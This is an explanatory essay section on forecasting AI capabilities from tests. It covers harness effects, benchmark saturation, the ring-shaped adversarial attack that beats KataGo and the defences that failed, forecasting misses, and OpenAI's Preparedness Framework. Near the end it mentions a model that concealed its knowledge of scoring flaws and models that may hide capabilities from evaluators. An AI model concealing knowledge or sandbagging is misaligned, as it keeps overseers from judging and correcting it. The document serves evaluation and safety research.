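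*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. In that study, exact scores were harder to predict when the harness changed, but the order of the models remained stable. A company can therefore be more confident that a new model will beat its predecessor in a customer's software than that it will reach a particular score there, such as 80%.

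Tests that have become too easy can still help predict how a model will perform on harder ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such predictions could be based on how a newer model solved tasks that the leading models of the previous half-year had all solved. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions and judged which suggested greater ability. Using these judgments reduced the prediction error by a factor of 5.3 across 16 newer models. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge made the predictions for programming, cybersecurity and science much worse.

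The baseline was easy to beat because it predicted that every new model would have the average ability of the older ones. Even so, the method failed to beat it in mathematics and science in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which wrote out long chains of thought before answering. The method had learned from one kind of model and misjudged a new kind, so forecasts of this type are likely to fail when progress takes an unexpected form.

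Tests of specific skills may help predict a system's performance when conditions change. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with product reviews, tests of skills such as handling negation tended to improve predictions more for product categories less like the one used in training. They suggest that predictions for similar categories were already good and left little to improve.

### A weakness that ordinary games did not reveal

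Good performance over a wide range of situations can hide a serious weakness. KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another network solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although it did not play Go well in general.

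In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo responds too late to save the group, apparently because it overestimates how safe ring-shaped groups are. Human players learned the strategy and used it to win without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading programs.

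Such rings are rare in ordinary play, so KataGo could win thousands of games without the weakness showing. The one-layer adder's trouble with long carries was similarly hard to notice, but its errors turned up at random in about 1% of sums, whereas an opponent who knows about the rings can produce one in almost every game. An average score therefore predicts performance only while nobody is looking for the exceptions, and people constantly look for them in widely used AI systems.

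Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained the program on constructed positions of this type, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different network architecture. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The retrained programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule.

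Defending a Go program should be relatively easy, because the rules are exact, the program is far stronger than its opponents, and everybody agrees on who has won. Language models face a much wider range of inputs, so it would be surprising if they had no weaknesses of this kind.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The Go result showed that people can overestimate a system, but recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

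The Riemann hypothesis is the most striking example. Mowshowitz reports that just before Alpöge announced the proof in November 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution in 2035, and in July its prediction had still been in the 2040s. He points out that many forecasters don't update their predictions, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Tao suggested in October that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

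Claude did no better. Asked about a 40-day window, it put the probability of a solution at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Even the slow public forecast, which gave a 50% chance of a solution by mid-2035, implies about 0.9% for any 40 days if the chance is the same every day. Claude's estimate was much lower, although its question may have been narrower. When Claude reviewed the mistake, it recognised that it should have treated the question as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

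One early success can't show that forecasters are badly calibrated, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. People also remember the forecasts that failed most spectacularly. But this error is in the same direction as the institute's finding, and there are good reasons to expect underestimates. Tests with low limits underestimate current models, and long tasks seem out of reach until shortly before models can do them. A proof that depends on a mathematician and a model working together is even harder to predict from tests of the model alone.

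Forecasters can also overcorrect. P versus NP is another famous open problem, and within a week of the announcement, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the change an overreaction.

### Decisions without proof

Developers must decide whether to release a model before these questions are answered. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for evaluations to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Evaluators should use the most capable settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, evaluators should also train the model further, since an attacker could do the same. The framework still describes the result as "a lower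 bound, rather than a ceiling".

Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in 0.5% of its attempts. It has a 37% chance of failing all 200 attempts in a test, and its evaluators might well conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. A success rate that would mean an ordinary product feature doesn't work may therefore be high enough to require safeguards when the capability is dangerous.

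In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and in September it classified the model as Critical. In August OpenAI was describing the limits of the evidence, not claiming that Astra had the capability. Acting on that uncertainty makes sense when a missed capability would do far more damage than an unnecessary delay. A company that waited for proof would leave its model without the stronger protection until its tests were good enough to detect the capability.

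A sufficiently sceptical evaluator can never rule anything out, so the rule is useful only if the company says in advance how hard evaluators must try and which results would be reassuring enough. Otherwise the decision depends on how cautious the company feels or how much it wants to release the model.

### Before release, after release and inside the model

Tests before release are best at showing that a system can do something. They can also estimate how often it will fail, if customers use it for similar work with a similar harness. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend that tests for a particular product include only the questions and circumstances it could meet in use. A model that has memorised the answers to a fixed set of customer questions may be reliable on a help page that offers only those questions, though it would fail elsewhere. When testing for dangerous capabilities,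 testers should instead search for the circumstances in which the model does best.

Monitoring after release covers the tasks people actually give a system, including those no tester thought of. It can show that a failure is more common than the tests suggested, or that a new harness has made the system more capable. But it finds a problem only after the problem has occurred, and only if someone notices. AISI, for example, learned of its agents' actions against real people only afterwards. Monitoring is also impossible where the developer has no access, such as when customers run a model on their own computers.

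Inspecting a model's internals can sometimes answer questions that its behaviour alone cannot. Quirke and Barez, for example, used inspection to predict which sums their one-layer adder would get wrong. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers might also find internal signs of whether a model is trying, which would help show whether it lacks a capability or is hiding it. Lindsey and colleagues found something close to this in the model that concealed its knowledge of scoring flaws, but they knew from its training what to look for. Inspection is much less useful for proving that a capability is absent, because even the most detailed traces by Lindsey and colleagues leave out most of what happens in a model.
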